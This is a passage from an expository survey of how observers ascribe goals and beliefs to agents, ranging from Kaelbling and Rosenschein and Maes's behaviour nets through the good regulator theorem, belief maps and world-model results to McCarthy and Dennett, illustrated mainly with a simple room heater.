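They also use the definition to connect commitment with forgetting. Suppose a hungry agent has two drawers, with an apple in the left one and a sandwich in the right one, and one part of the agent carries all of this information. Opening either drawer would be enough to find food, so both are goals. A second part computes its value from the first but has the same value whether or not the apple is there. It has lost the information that opening the left drawer would help, so only opening the right drawer remains a goal. We can say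 that it has forgotten the apple, or that it has committed to the sandwich. Similarly, the heater's on state commits to heating at 20 degrees because it has lost the information that the room is no longer at 19. But forgetting doesn't always produce a commitment. If a part has the same value when the only food is on the left as when it is on the right, then opening the left drawer isn't a goal by itself, and neither is opening the right.

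Awkwardly, the subgoaling axiom makes anything that implies a goal a goal as well. Since the on state has the goal of heating, it also has the goal of heating while the curtains burn. A contradiction implies everything, so it is always a goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein noted this and added that in practice they were interested only in non-trivial goals. This restriction excludes the contradiction but not the burning curtains. An observer can exclude both by reporting only the weakest goal that concerns the agent's own action, which for the on state is to heat.

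It is harder to say where N comes from. A designer knows what the machine is for and can choose N accordingly. But someone who finds an unfamiliar device and wants to know its goal would have to supply N, the most important part of the answer, before starting. G therefore describes how an agent's momentary goals follow from a final goal that the observer still has to choose.

### Gapps

Kaelbling and Rosenschein used this account of goals in Gapps, a programming language for a robot's actions, as Ruler was for its information. The programmer writes a top-level goal and rules that reduce goals to more specific ones. A goal can be to perform an action now, to achieve a condition, or to maintain one. For example, a rule might reduce the goal of having a hammer and a saw at the same time to fetching the nearer tool, then keeping hold of it while fetching the other.

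The compiler applies these rules until it has a list of conditions, each paired with an action, and turns the list into a circuit. The circuit performs the action paired with the first condition in the list that is true. All the reasoning about goals happens before the robot starts.

The programmer can also rank goals. One robot must avoid crashing, move a block to another room, and avoid bothering people, in that order. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position to push it without touching a wall, so it gives up the least important goal and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The circuit only tests conditions in a fixed order, though an observer could easily suppose that the robot had weighed up the nuisance of asking.

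Gapps uses a weak definition of an action leading to a goal. If the robot has to achieve a condition, an action qualifies as long as the condition could still come true eventually. A robot on its way to the kitchen could therefore walk away from it indefinitely, since it could always turn round later. Kaelbling and Rosenschein would have preferred to require progress, but found it difficult to define progress for every domain. Programmers could add a stronger definition for their own domains.

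### Goals as parts of the agent

Pattie Maes objected that reactive systems had no goals and could not anticipate the results of their actions. Traditional planners had goals but were too slow. Her 1990 article *Situated Agents Can Have Goals* belongs to a series on a design meant to combine the advantages of both. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes 1989) treats an agent as a collection of modules, each competent at one thing. The agent's choice of action emerges from the way the modules activate and inhibit one another.

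In *Adaptive Action Selection*, Maes (1991) illustrates the mechanism with a robot that sands boards. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, a list of conditions it is likely to make true, a list of those it is likely to make false, and a number for its current activation. The module for picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand, and its main effect is to put the board in the hand. The robot also has goals, each with a strength, such as sanding the board (40) and spray-painting itself (90).

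The sanding goal adds activation to the sanding module. This module can't run yet because the robot isn't holding the board. It therefore passes some activation back to the module for picking up the board. That module also gains activation because a board is within reach, and it passes some forward to the sanding module. At each step, the agent runs the most active module that can run, if its activation exceeds a threshold. If the robot picks up the board, that module's activation drops to zero, and sanding becomes possible. The sanding module now inhibits the module for putting the board down. Once the robot has sanded the board, the result becomes a "protected" goal, which inhibits any module that might undo it.

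The robot never writes a plan, but the spreading activation can favour a whole sequence of actions before the first one begins. It is also fairly easy to say what each module means. The survey entry *Maes* (1994) notes that a designer specifies a module by its conditions and effects, whereas the nodes of a neural network have meaning only within the network.

For this robot, "it has the goal of sanding the board" is true because the goal is in its list, much as it would be for a classical agent, but being in the list can't be enough. One of the mechanism's five adjustable parameters sets how much activation the goals supply. If the designer sets it to zero, the sanding goal stays in the list with strength 40 but no longer makes sanding more likely, and it would be strange to say that the robot still wants a sanded board. The entry counts as a goal only when it has the right effect on behaviour,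 and the heater achieves a similar effect without an entry. The list is still useful to an observer who can inspect it, because if the strength of the sanding goal rises from 40 to 200, the observer can expect the robot to favour sanding over painting before it has done either.

Critics mostly asked how well the mechanism worked. Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, tested it in a detailed simulation of the choices a wild animal faces, and argued that central aspects of its design kept it from handling them well. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, found that a reactive system with a hierarchy outperformed fully parallel ones in the same simulation.

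*Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (Rhodes, 1995) describes a failure that also bears on the definition. To put a ball in a box, a robot must be holding the ball and have the box within reach. It may go to the box first, leave to look for the ball, and then return without it, repeatedly. "Ball in box" stays in its list of goals throughout, but someone who saw only the robot's movements would have little reason to say it had that goal.

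The mechanism also has no variables, so a robot that has to find, approach and pick up any of 50 tools needs 150 modules. Rhodes added a slot for the tool that the robot is attending to. The robot then needs only three general modules and 50 more, one to put each tool in the slot. Rhodes also let designers specify the order in which a module's conditions should come true, which stops the robot from going to the box too early. When an action failed, the extended version still sometimes repeated it forever or wavered between two ways of reaching a goal.

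### A logic of wanting

An observer can also define wanting, like knowing, over possible histories. Seel (1989), in *Agent theories and architectures*, analysed the agent in a Skinner box with an "epistemic-conative" temporal logic, which has operators for knowledge, wanting and time. In Seel's interpretation, the formulas of such a logic describe the same automata that an engineer would use, so the automata don't need an extra part for wanting.

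Logicians commonly count some of the possible histories as successful, and say that an agent wants p if p is true in all of the successful ones. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque did something similar in a 1990 logic of intention. In the box with two levers, suppose success means getting food on the next press, and suppose the observer treats pressing either lever as possible, whatever the agent's rule requires. If the food could be on either side, there are two successful histories, one for each lever. The agent presses the lever with the food in both, but presses the right-hand lever in only one. So it wants to press the lever with the food, but doesn't want to press the right-hand lever in particular. If it then presses the left-hand lever and gets no food, only histories with food on the right remain, so it now wants to press the right-hand lever. What it wants has changed because of what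 it has learned, although success still means getting food.

This definition reverses G. By G, a goal is anything that is enough for success, so pressing the right lever while the cage burns counts as a goal. In the logic of wanting, a goal is anything that is true whenever the agent succeeds, so if the lever always clicks when it delivers food, the agent wants the click. The definition has the same problem with side effects when it is applied to people. It implies that someone who wants a tooth filled, and knows it will hurt, wants the pain, when in fact they don't.

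One remedy is to include more histories, such as some in which the lever delivers food silently. If those count as successes, the click no longer occurs in every success. But the observer must decide whether they count, and they wouldn't if the agent wanted the click. An experimenter could fit a silent lever and see whether the agent keeps pressing it, but an observer who only watches the ordinary box can't tell whether the agent wants the click.

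### Goals inferred from completed runs

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, had a program work out its own goals from what it had done. One component, the executor, performs a task by following instructions and has no representation of a goal. Another, the observer, receives the same sensor data along with the executor's actions. The observer is part of the agent, but its method would work equally well from outside. It collects the final states of many runs and keeps only the facts that are true in all of them. It then discards facts that never change, such as "A is a block", and takes the rest to be the agent's goal.

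The researchers tried this with three blocks, A, B and C, and four places on a table. The executor ran once from each of the 120 possible starting arrangements, and always built a stack with A on B and B on C, in any of the four places. Many runs matter because an observer who saw only one run, ending with the stack in the first place, would have to include "C is in the first place" in the goal. The observer can drop that condition after seeing a run that ends with the stack somewhere else.

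After all 120 runs, the inferred goal was that A is on B, B is on C, and nothing is on A. Having nothing on A is a side effect, like the lever's click, because no block is left to put there once the stack is complete. Botelho and colleagues acknowledged the problem and proposed experiments to separate true goals from mere necessities. There would be far too many possible experiments, so the program would first have to identify doubtful goals, which might include any fact that is a precondition of every action that achieves another goal.

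The inferred goal was also useful for planning. The executor sometimes wasted moves, but when the researchers gave a planning program the inferred goal and the observer's descriptions of the available actions, the program found more efficient ways to build the stack. A record of the executor's moves would not have been enough, because it would not have shown which results mattered and which moves the program could leave out.

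The method assumes that every run ends in success and that the observer can tell when a run has ended. It needs the first assumption because it would otherwise give a chess program that lost every game the goal of losing. But making that assumption means that someone has already judged the final states to be good, just as a designer has to choose N. The assumption also does not exclude the marble. If someone releases it from 120 points around the bowl and counts each run as a success once the marble stops, the method gives it the goal of being at the bottom.

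The heater poses the opposite problem because its runs have no final state. Botelho and colleagues left persistent goals, such as staying alive, for later work.

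## Reading beliefs off an agent that keeps things in order

Keeping a room near 20 degrees is a persistent goal. Engineers call such a task *regulation*, which means keeping something within acceptable limits despite disturbances. A famous claim from cybernetics connects regulation with belief: anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of that system (Conant and Ashby, 1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*). If they were right, an observer could learn from the heater's success alone that it models the room.

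### What Conant and Ashby proved

One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter must respond so that the shot still hits. In general, the system is in some state, the regulator makes some response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby assumed that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how widely they scatter. A regulator is optimal if no other gives a lower entropy.

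In each state of the system, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome z<sub>1</sub> and others to z<sub>2</sub>, the regulator could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability towards a response that produces the more common outcome, so it would not be optimal. The regulator therefore needs only one response in each state, and the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. This function is all that Conant and Ashby meant by a model. They concluded that designers must build models and that the brain must model its environment.

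The definition is very weak. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator that responds the same way to every state would also count, because a constant function is still a function. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions similar criticisms, including that the proof does not clearly establish the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. Conant and Ashby allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, but called these "unnecessarily complex".

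The theorem doesn't cover the heater, because the heater isn't optimal, although it always keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees. In the four-step cycle, the room is at 19 degrees a quarter of the time, at 20 half the time and at 21 a quarter of the time. If the outcome is the next temperature, the heater's outcomes have the same frequencies and an entropy of 1.5 bits. If the current temperatures kept those frequencies, a controller that always heated at 20 would have only two outcomes, 20 and 21, and an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcomes anyone wants, so a heater that held the room at exactly 40 degrees would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

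Researchers in Artificial Life, which studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, had meanwhile produced many agents that, like Brooks's robots and Toast, did their tasks with no apparent model. These agents seem to contradict the theorem's title, but they do not contradict the theorem as Conant and Ashby proved it.

### Good sets and regulating sets

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem, which also covers such agents. They use the pair of coupled machines described earlier. The agent has states X, a readout function r and an update function u, and the environment has states Y and a function e.

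The observer begins by choosing a *good set* G, which contains the joint states that count as success. For the heater, let G contain every joint state in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. There are six of these, because the controller can be on or off at each of the three temperatures. G contains joint states rather than environment states so that success can depend on the agent's own condition too. For an animal, G might contain every joint state in which its body temperature is healthy.

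Being in the good set now doesn't guarantee staying there. From (on, 21) the heater warms the room to 22 degrees, and from (off, 19) it lets the room cool to 18. A set of joint states is *forward-closed* if the system never leaves it once inside. A *regulating set* R is a set of joint states that is forward-closed, lies within G and is not empty. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. For the heater, the four states of the cycle form a regulating set:

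R = {(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 20), (off, 21)}.

### Belief maps

A *belief map* ψ assigns to each agent state x the set ψ(x) of environment states that the observer takes the agent to think possible. If ψ(x) has one member, the agent is certain, and if ψ(x) contains every environment state, the agent rules nothing out. If ψ(x) is empty, the agent's beliefs are absurd, because no environment could fit them. The observer also chooses a model, a second environment machine with states Z and function f, to represent how the agent thinks its environment works. The model may differ from the real environment.

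The beliefs have to change as a sensible reasoner's would. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, performs action a, and then senses s. The new state must belong to the set

update(B, a, s) = {z′ : (z′, s) = f(z, a) for some z in B}.

In other words, the reasoner works out where each state in B would have led, and throws out the results that don't fit the new sensor value. Virgo and colleagues also allow the reasoner to forget, by ending up with a larger set that includes this one. A belief map is therefore *consistent* if, for every agent state x and every sensor value s,

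update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The left side is what a perfect reasoner would conclude, and the right side is what the observer says the agent believes in its next state.

The heater's regulating set suggests reading the on state as "the room is at 19 or 20" and the off state as "the room is at 20 or 21". With the ordinary room as the model, there are six cases to check:

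| State and belief | Action | Reading | A perfect reasoner concludes | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on: 19 or 20 | heat | low | (impossible) | on: 19 or 20 |
| on: 19 or 20 | heat | mid | 20 | on: 19 or 20 |
| on: 19 or 20 | heat | high | 21 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off: 20 or 21 | idle | low | 19 | on: 19 or 20 |
| off: 20 or 21 | idle | mid | 20 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off: 20 or 21 | idle | high | (impossible) | off: 20 or 21 |

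The belief map passes in every case. It also shows that the heater forgets at every step of its cycle. After any of the four possible readings, a perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the heater's next state always leaves two temperatures possible. This does no harm, because heating is safe at both 19 and 20 degrees, and idling is safe at both 20 and 21.

In the other two cases, the model rules out the reading. The perfect reasoner's set is then empty, and the empty set is contained in every set, so the condition doesn't restrict what the agent believes next. This helps with the heater whose thermometer has stuck at low. Once the controller is on, the model rules out every further low reading, yet the controller stays on and the room climbs to 30 degrees. An observer who keeps the ordinary room as the model will still say the heater believes the room is at 19 or 20. This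 belief is false, whereas the information a state carries, in Kaelbling and Rosenschein's sense, is always true.

### The theorem and its proof

The reading of the heater's two states came straight from the regulating set. In general, the observer can define

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The main lemma in the proof is that R is forward-closed if and only if this ψ is a consistent belief map with the real environment as its model. Suppose (x, y) is in R and the environment responds to the agent's action with (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)). R is forward-closed if the next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is always in R too. By the definition of ψ, this means that whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). For fixed x and s, the set of all y′ that can arise from some y in ψ(x) along with the sensor value s is update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So R is forward-closed exactly when update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every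 x and s, which is the definition of consistency.

Both conditions fail if an observer reads the off state as "the room is at exactly 21", which amounts to removing (off, 20) from R. The remaining set isn't forward-closed, because (off, 21) leads to (off, 20). The belief map fails at the same point. Someone who is sure the room is at 21 degrees, lets it cool and then reads mid has to conclude that it is now at 20. But the controller is still off, which is supposed to mean that the room is at 21.

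The observer can treat the good set in the same way. The *normative map*

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

gives the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal when the agent is in state x. For the heater, φ gives 19, 20 and 21 in both states. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a *subjective good regulator* if it has a consistent belief map, if ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, and if ψ(x) is not empty for at least one x. Such an agent always believes that its goal is satisfied and, by its own model, its actions will keep it satisfied.

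According to the theorem, for any G and R, with φ and ψ defined from them as above and the real environment used as the model, the agent meets the conditions for a good regulator exactly when it meets those for a subjective one. The proof shows that the conditions correspond one by one. By the lemma, R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies within G exactly when every ψ(x) lies within φ(x).

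The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definitions. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, the result doesn't require the regulator to be optimal or simple, or to see the whole state of its environment. It also covers agents that regulate only themselves, such as Conant and Ashby's example of a cow that keeps its blood at a steady temperature. Even if the good set concerns only the cow's blood, the regulating set pairs each state of the cow with states of its surroundings, so the beliefs it yields are about the surroundings.

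### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop also keeps something in order. It has only one state, one "action" and one "sensor value", so its regulating set amounts to a set of environment states, such as those in which the door is open and will stay open. By the theorem, the doorstop believes that the environment is in one of these states. This belief is consistent, because if the environment is in the set now, it will still be in it at the next step. But the belief never changes. The set might be complicated, and involve the weather and everyone in the building, but none of this complexity corresponds to any difference within the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and see no need to take it seriously.

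Their contrasting example is a detective who looks for clues, talks to witnesses and rules out suspects. Each discovery changes the detective's state and the belief that the theorem assigns to it. The detective's next action depends on what has turned up so far and affects what turns up later. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment and think this makes the interpretation worth having, but they do not say how to measure the intertwining.

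The heater falls between the two, because its belief changes, but only between two sets that overlap at 20 degrees. Many of the agents from Artificial Life also fall in between, because they rely partly on their own states and partly on how their surroundings and bodies work. So Virgo and colleagues reply that these apparent counterexamples do have models in the theorem's sense, but the models may be close to trivial. For the same reason, they don't repeat Conant and Ashby's advice that designers start by building a model, since a designer who wants to hold a door open can put something heavy in front of it.

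### What the observer chooses

One of the three choices an observer has to make when using the theorem is what to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies. The definitions treat the heater and the room alike, apart from the order of events within a step, so the observer can also treat the room as the agent and use the heater's regulating set to assign it beliefs. The room then "believes" that the heater is on at 19 degrees, that it is off at 21, and that it could be either at 20. These beliefs update as consistently as the heater's do.

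The observer also chooses the good set. A heater with a burnt-out element lets the room get colder, so it is a good regulator for an observer who counts every temperature below 20 degrees as success. According to Virgo and colleagues, the good set isn't a physical property of the system. It might come from a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

The observer's last choice is which regulating set to use, since one good set can contain several. Suppose that any temperature from 18 to 22 counts as success. The observer can use the four-step cycle alone or add (on, 18), (on, 21), (off, 19) and (off, 22), all of which lead into the cycle without leaving the range. With this larger set, the on state stands for the belief that the temperature is 18 to 21, instead of 19 or 20. The heater has not changed, but the belief attributed to it is less certain.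 Virgo and colleagues note that the largest regulating set is always available, though a smaller one may be easier to find or to prove correct.

Even so, the observer can't ascribe anything they like. If only exactly 20 degrees counts as success, the heater has no regulating set, because it always takes the room away from 20 at the next step. Once the observer has fixed the boundary, the model and a proposed belief map, whether the map is consistent depends only on the machine. Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's part. A theorist could study every possible boundary and goal at once, or score them numerically. For living things, the good set might contain only the states in which the organism still exists.

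### Beliefs with probabilities

The belief map has a probabilistic predecessor in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which considers machines' inputs but not their effects on the world. An *interpretation map* assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over something the machine can't observe directly. The observer also supplies a model of how this hidden thing changes and produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after every input the model allows, the distribution for the machine's new state is the one Bayes' theorem gives.

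One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input, say heads and tails, and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. It only adds 1 for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail, but an observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose one coin lands heads three times out of four and the other once out of four, and the machine starts by treating them as equally likely. If the stored difference is d, Bayes' theorem gives the first coin odds of 3<sup>d</sup> to 1. After two more heads than tails, the odds are 9 to 1. Another head raises the difference to 3 and the odds to 27 to 1, as Bayes' theorem requires.

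An observer can interpret a machine that counts heads and tails separately in at least two ways. The two counts determine the difference between them, so the observer can say that the machine is choosing between the same two coins. The observer can also say that it is estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. Examining the machine's workings would not show which interpretation is correct, though the designer's intentions might.

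The beliefs can also be consistent but wrong. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the difference machine stays close to even odds forever. Under this interpretation, it assumes that the tosses are independent, so it cannot learn the pattern.

The probabilistic definition is stricter than the later one because it doesn't permit forgetting. The heater fails it if the model is the ordinary room, since the on state would have to mean "certainly 19" after a low reading and "certainly 20" after a mid one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that, under this definition, a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. If the heater's switch had even a tiny chance of ending up in either position after any reading, it would have only trivial interpretations. The 2025 theorem avoids probabilities by assuming that both machines are deterministic,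 and according to the 2025 paper, it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to random ones.

### The internal model principle

The *internal model principle* is control theorists' own version of Conant and Ashby's idea. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates one form of it and sets out its assumptions. The system has three parts: an environment that produces disturbances and that nothing else affects, a *plant* (the thing to be regulated), and a controller that can observe the plant's whole state.

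For example, suppose the environment alternates between night and day. The room loses 1 degree each night unless the heater runs, and its temperature stays the same by day. A controller that alternates between heating and idling can hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, as long as it heats at night. Suppose it uses the room's temperature only to correct its timing when the room is not at 20. Once its timing is right, it would keep heating at night and idling by day even if it stopped sensing the room.

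In this account, one system models another if there is a function μ from the states of the second onto the states of the first such that

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x).

Here μ maps night to "heat" and day to "idle". Advancing one step and then applying μ gives the same result as applying μ and then advancing one step, so the controller is a simplified copy of the alternation between night and day. Agre and Horswill used the same kind of condition to show that an agent can treat a complicated kitchen as a simple one.

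The principle assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, whatever state it starts in, and that the controller then runs without depending on the plant. Baltieri and colleagues show that these assumptions are enough to make the controller a model of the whole system, including the controller. To make it a model of the environment alone, control theorists add the assumption that, in the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption strong and hard to justify.

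The ordinary heater violates the requirement that the controller run by itself. Even within the cycle, a heater that is on stays on after a mid reading and turns off after a high one, so its next state depends on the reading. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many practical controllers that keep something within a margin of error despite noise also violate this requirement.

They also connect this kind of model to beliefs by using μ in reverse. The "heat" state then means "it is night", and the "idle" state means "it is day". They prove that such beliefs always update consistently, in a version of Bayesian reasoning that distinguishes only the possible from the impossible. But the beliefs are very limited, because they never depend on an observation and, unlike the heater's beliefs at 20 degrees, never overlap.

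In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that the internal model principle and Conant and Ashby's theorem both define "internal model" so broadly that systems that use no model qualify. On this view, neither is evidence that agents need internal models. A real model would have to make predictions that represent variables in the world, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The 2025 theorem escapes the objection only because it makes a weaker claim, that an observer *can* interpret a good regulator as having a model. It does not show that the regulator contains or uses one.

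### Agents with many goals

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator would have to store something that deserves to be called a model. The regulator gets its information in two parts, and must select what to store from the first part before the second determines which of many tasks it faces. Suppose that it always acts optimally but stores as little as possible, and that the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states, given the first part, matters in at least one task. What it stores must then be equivalent to those probabilities. For example, a heater that is only ever set to 20 degrees needs to store only whether to heat. If its owner may turn the dial to any temperature after the heater has taken its reading, the heater has to store the exact reading.

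Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also rely on variety of goals. They ask what an observer could learn about the environment from the policy of an agent that is good at many tasks. The environment has finitely many states, and each action in a given state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and always sees the current state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach s eventually, then be in s′ at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

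The agent's policy takes a goal as an additional input and is deterministic. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues don't assume anything about how the agent works inside. They prove that an observer who has only the policy can estimate the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, with an error of at most

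√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, even for an agent that often fails, but it is much less useful for rare events. With the same n and δ but a P of 0.01, the error could be about 0.015, which is larger than P.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a faulty heater succeeds 70% of the time when it tries to heat a room at 19 degrees. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can start with one action and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to heat the room from 19 degrees, or it can start with a different action and succeed more than k times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it is betting on. When k is 6, an optimal agent will bet on "more than 6", which has a probability of about 65%.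 When k is 7, it will switch to "at most 7", which has a probability of about 62%. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the chance of success is close to 70%. More attempts give a sharper estimate but need deeper goals, and ten attempts already involve 21 sub-goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only cares about the next step, we can't infer any limits on the probabilities from its policy, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

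They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. For the least experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10, and deeper goals reduced it only to 0.155. For the most experienced, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and deeper goals didn't reduce it further. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. However, the agents learned a model of the environment and used it to plan. The method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover one from behaviour. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising consequence, that agents built without a model end up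 with one anyway.

This claim is stronger than saying that an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. To interpret the heater, the observer must already have a description of the room. The heater can be interpreted as having a model of any environment it would regulate successfully, and its two states don't show which of these environments it is in. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the observer doesn't need to know the probabilities beforehand, because agents that do well at deep goals in noticeably different environments must have different policies. The method's result is also right or wrong about the world, whatever the observer's purposes.

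The claim applies to far fewer agents, however. The heater has one goal and no way to receive others, and Brooks's robots and Toast did not have to handle long, arbitrary lists of sub-goals either. Richens and colleagues take their result to mean that any truly general agent must learn a model, whereas Brooks hoped to do without one. But it doesn't follow that the agent uses the model to plan, since a gigantic table of the right response to every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. If the observer instead assumes that the agent acts competently *by its own model*, the same method recovers that model, including any mistakes in it.

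*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment, as long as δ is less than one half. It also shows that for deterministic agents that see everything, choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

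The extension has the strange consequence that the observer can recover the probabilities of moving between states even if all states look identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the best policy for these goals is to choose the right first action and then move at random, which eventually produces the required number of attempts. The agent can achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has done so. Its knowledge of the environment shows only in the first action, where it has to bet on the more likely result. By contrast, if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, an agent that sees no differences between states can be optimal without knowing anything about how they change.

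## Ascribing a goal and a belief together

A man walking through dry country passes close to a well and keeps going. He may not want water, or he may not know that the well is there. An observer can't tell which from the walk alone, but if she is sure that he is thirsty, she can conclude that he hasn't noticed the well, and if she is sure that he has noticed it, she can conclude that he isn't thirsty. Telling him about the well and watching again would help only if he believes what he hears.

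The definitions above avoid this problem because the observer fixes either the goal or the belief first. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's observer supplies a final goal, and an observer chooses a good set before reading a belief map off a regulator. Without such a choice, even the heater's behaviour fits more than one pair of goal and belief. If it is still heating at 30 degrees, its goal may be 20 degrees and it may wrongly believe that the room is colder than that, or its goal may be 40 degrees and its belief about the temperature may be correct.

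### McCarthy's conditions

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that "beliefs and goals may require joint treatment". He considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave an example from his own house, which was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

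McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s". The sentences belong to the observer's language, and the machine need not store them. He thought it impossible to write one such definition that would fit every machine in every world, so he proposed conditions for judging a complete assignment of beliefs:

- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another.
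- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones or come from observations and messages, and they don't change too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy treats a goal as a belief of the form "It would be good if ...".
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
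- The assignment is economical. It uses few beliefs, which change little, to account for what the machine does. A stone therefore gets none.

Several assignments may do reasonably well. The machine then counts as believing p only if all of them agree that it does.

McCarthy's thermostat works just like the heater. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He ascribes no belief about whether the heat is on. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but thinks such a simple case makes it clearer what the ascription involves.

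It also shows how an observer can ascribe a different belief and still account for the same behaviour by changing the goal to match. The table describes the heater's four-step cycle in three ways, the first of which is McCarthy's.

| Joint state | Action | Belief from the reading, fixed goal | Belief from the switch, fixed goal | Belief from the reading, changing goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (on, 19) | heat | too cold | too cold | at 19, wants 21 |
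| (on, 20) | heat | OK | too cold | at 20, wants 21 |
| (off, 21) | idle | too hot | too hot | at 21, wants 19 |
| (off, 20) | idle | OK | too hot | at 20, wants 19 |

The beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the heater are all true, but its actions at 20 degrees remain unexplained, as they were under Newell's principle of rationality. If the observer infers the beliefs from the switch instead, the heater acts rationally at all four steps, but half of its beliefs are false and it ignores every mid reading. If the observer lets the goal change with the switch, the beliefs are true and the actions rational, but the goal changes every two steps. Each description meets some of McCarthy's conditions well and others badly.

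McCarthy expected such ties to be rare. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two different ones unless the cryptogram is very short. If we could ascribe two radically different and equally good sets of beliefs to the people we know, he argued, we would have noticed. On this comparison, the heater is like a very short cryptogram because it does too little for us to settle on one goal and belief.

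### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the everyday method that such conditions are meant to capture. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

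The rules for ascribing beliefs and desires depend on each other. The observer ascribes as beliefs all the truths that are relevant to the system's desires and that its experience has made available. The desires include basic ones, such as survival, food and comfort, and whatever the system believes is the best means to them. The observer starts by assuming ordinary desires and senses. By default, the observer assumes that the man in dry country wants water and knows about any well in plain view. If he walks away from one, the observer needs a special explanation, such as a rumour that the well is dry. These defaults work because people resemble one another, so they help much less with an unfamiliar device.

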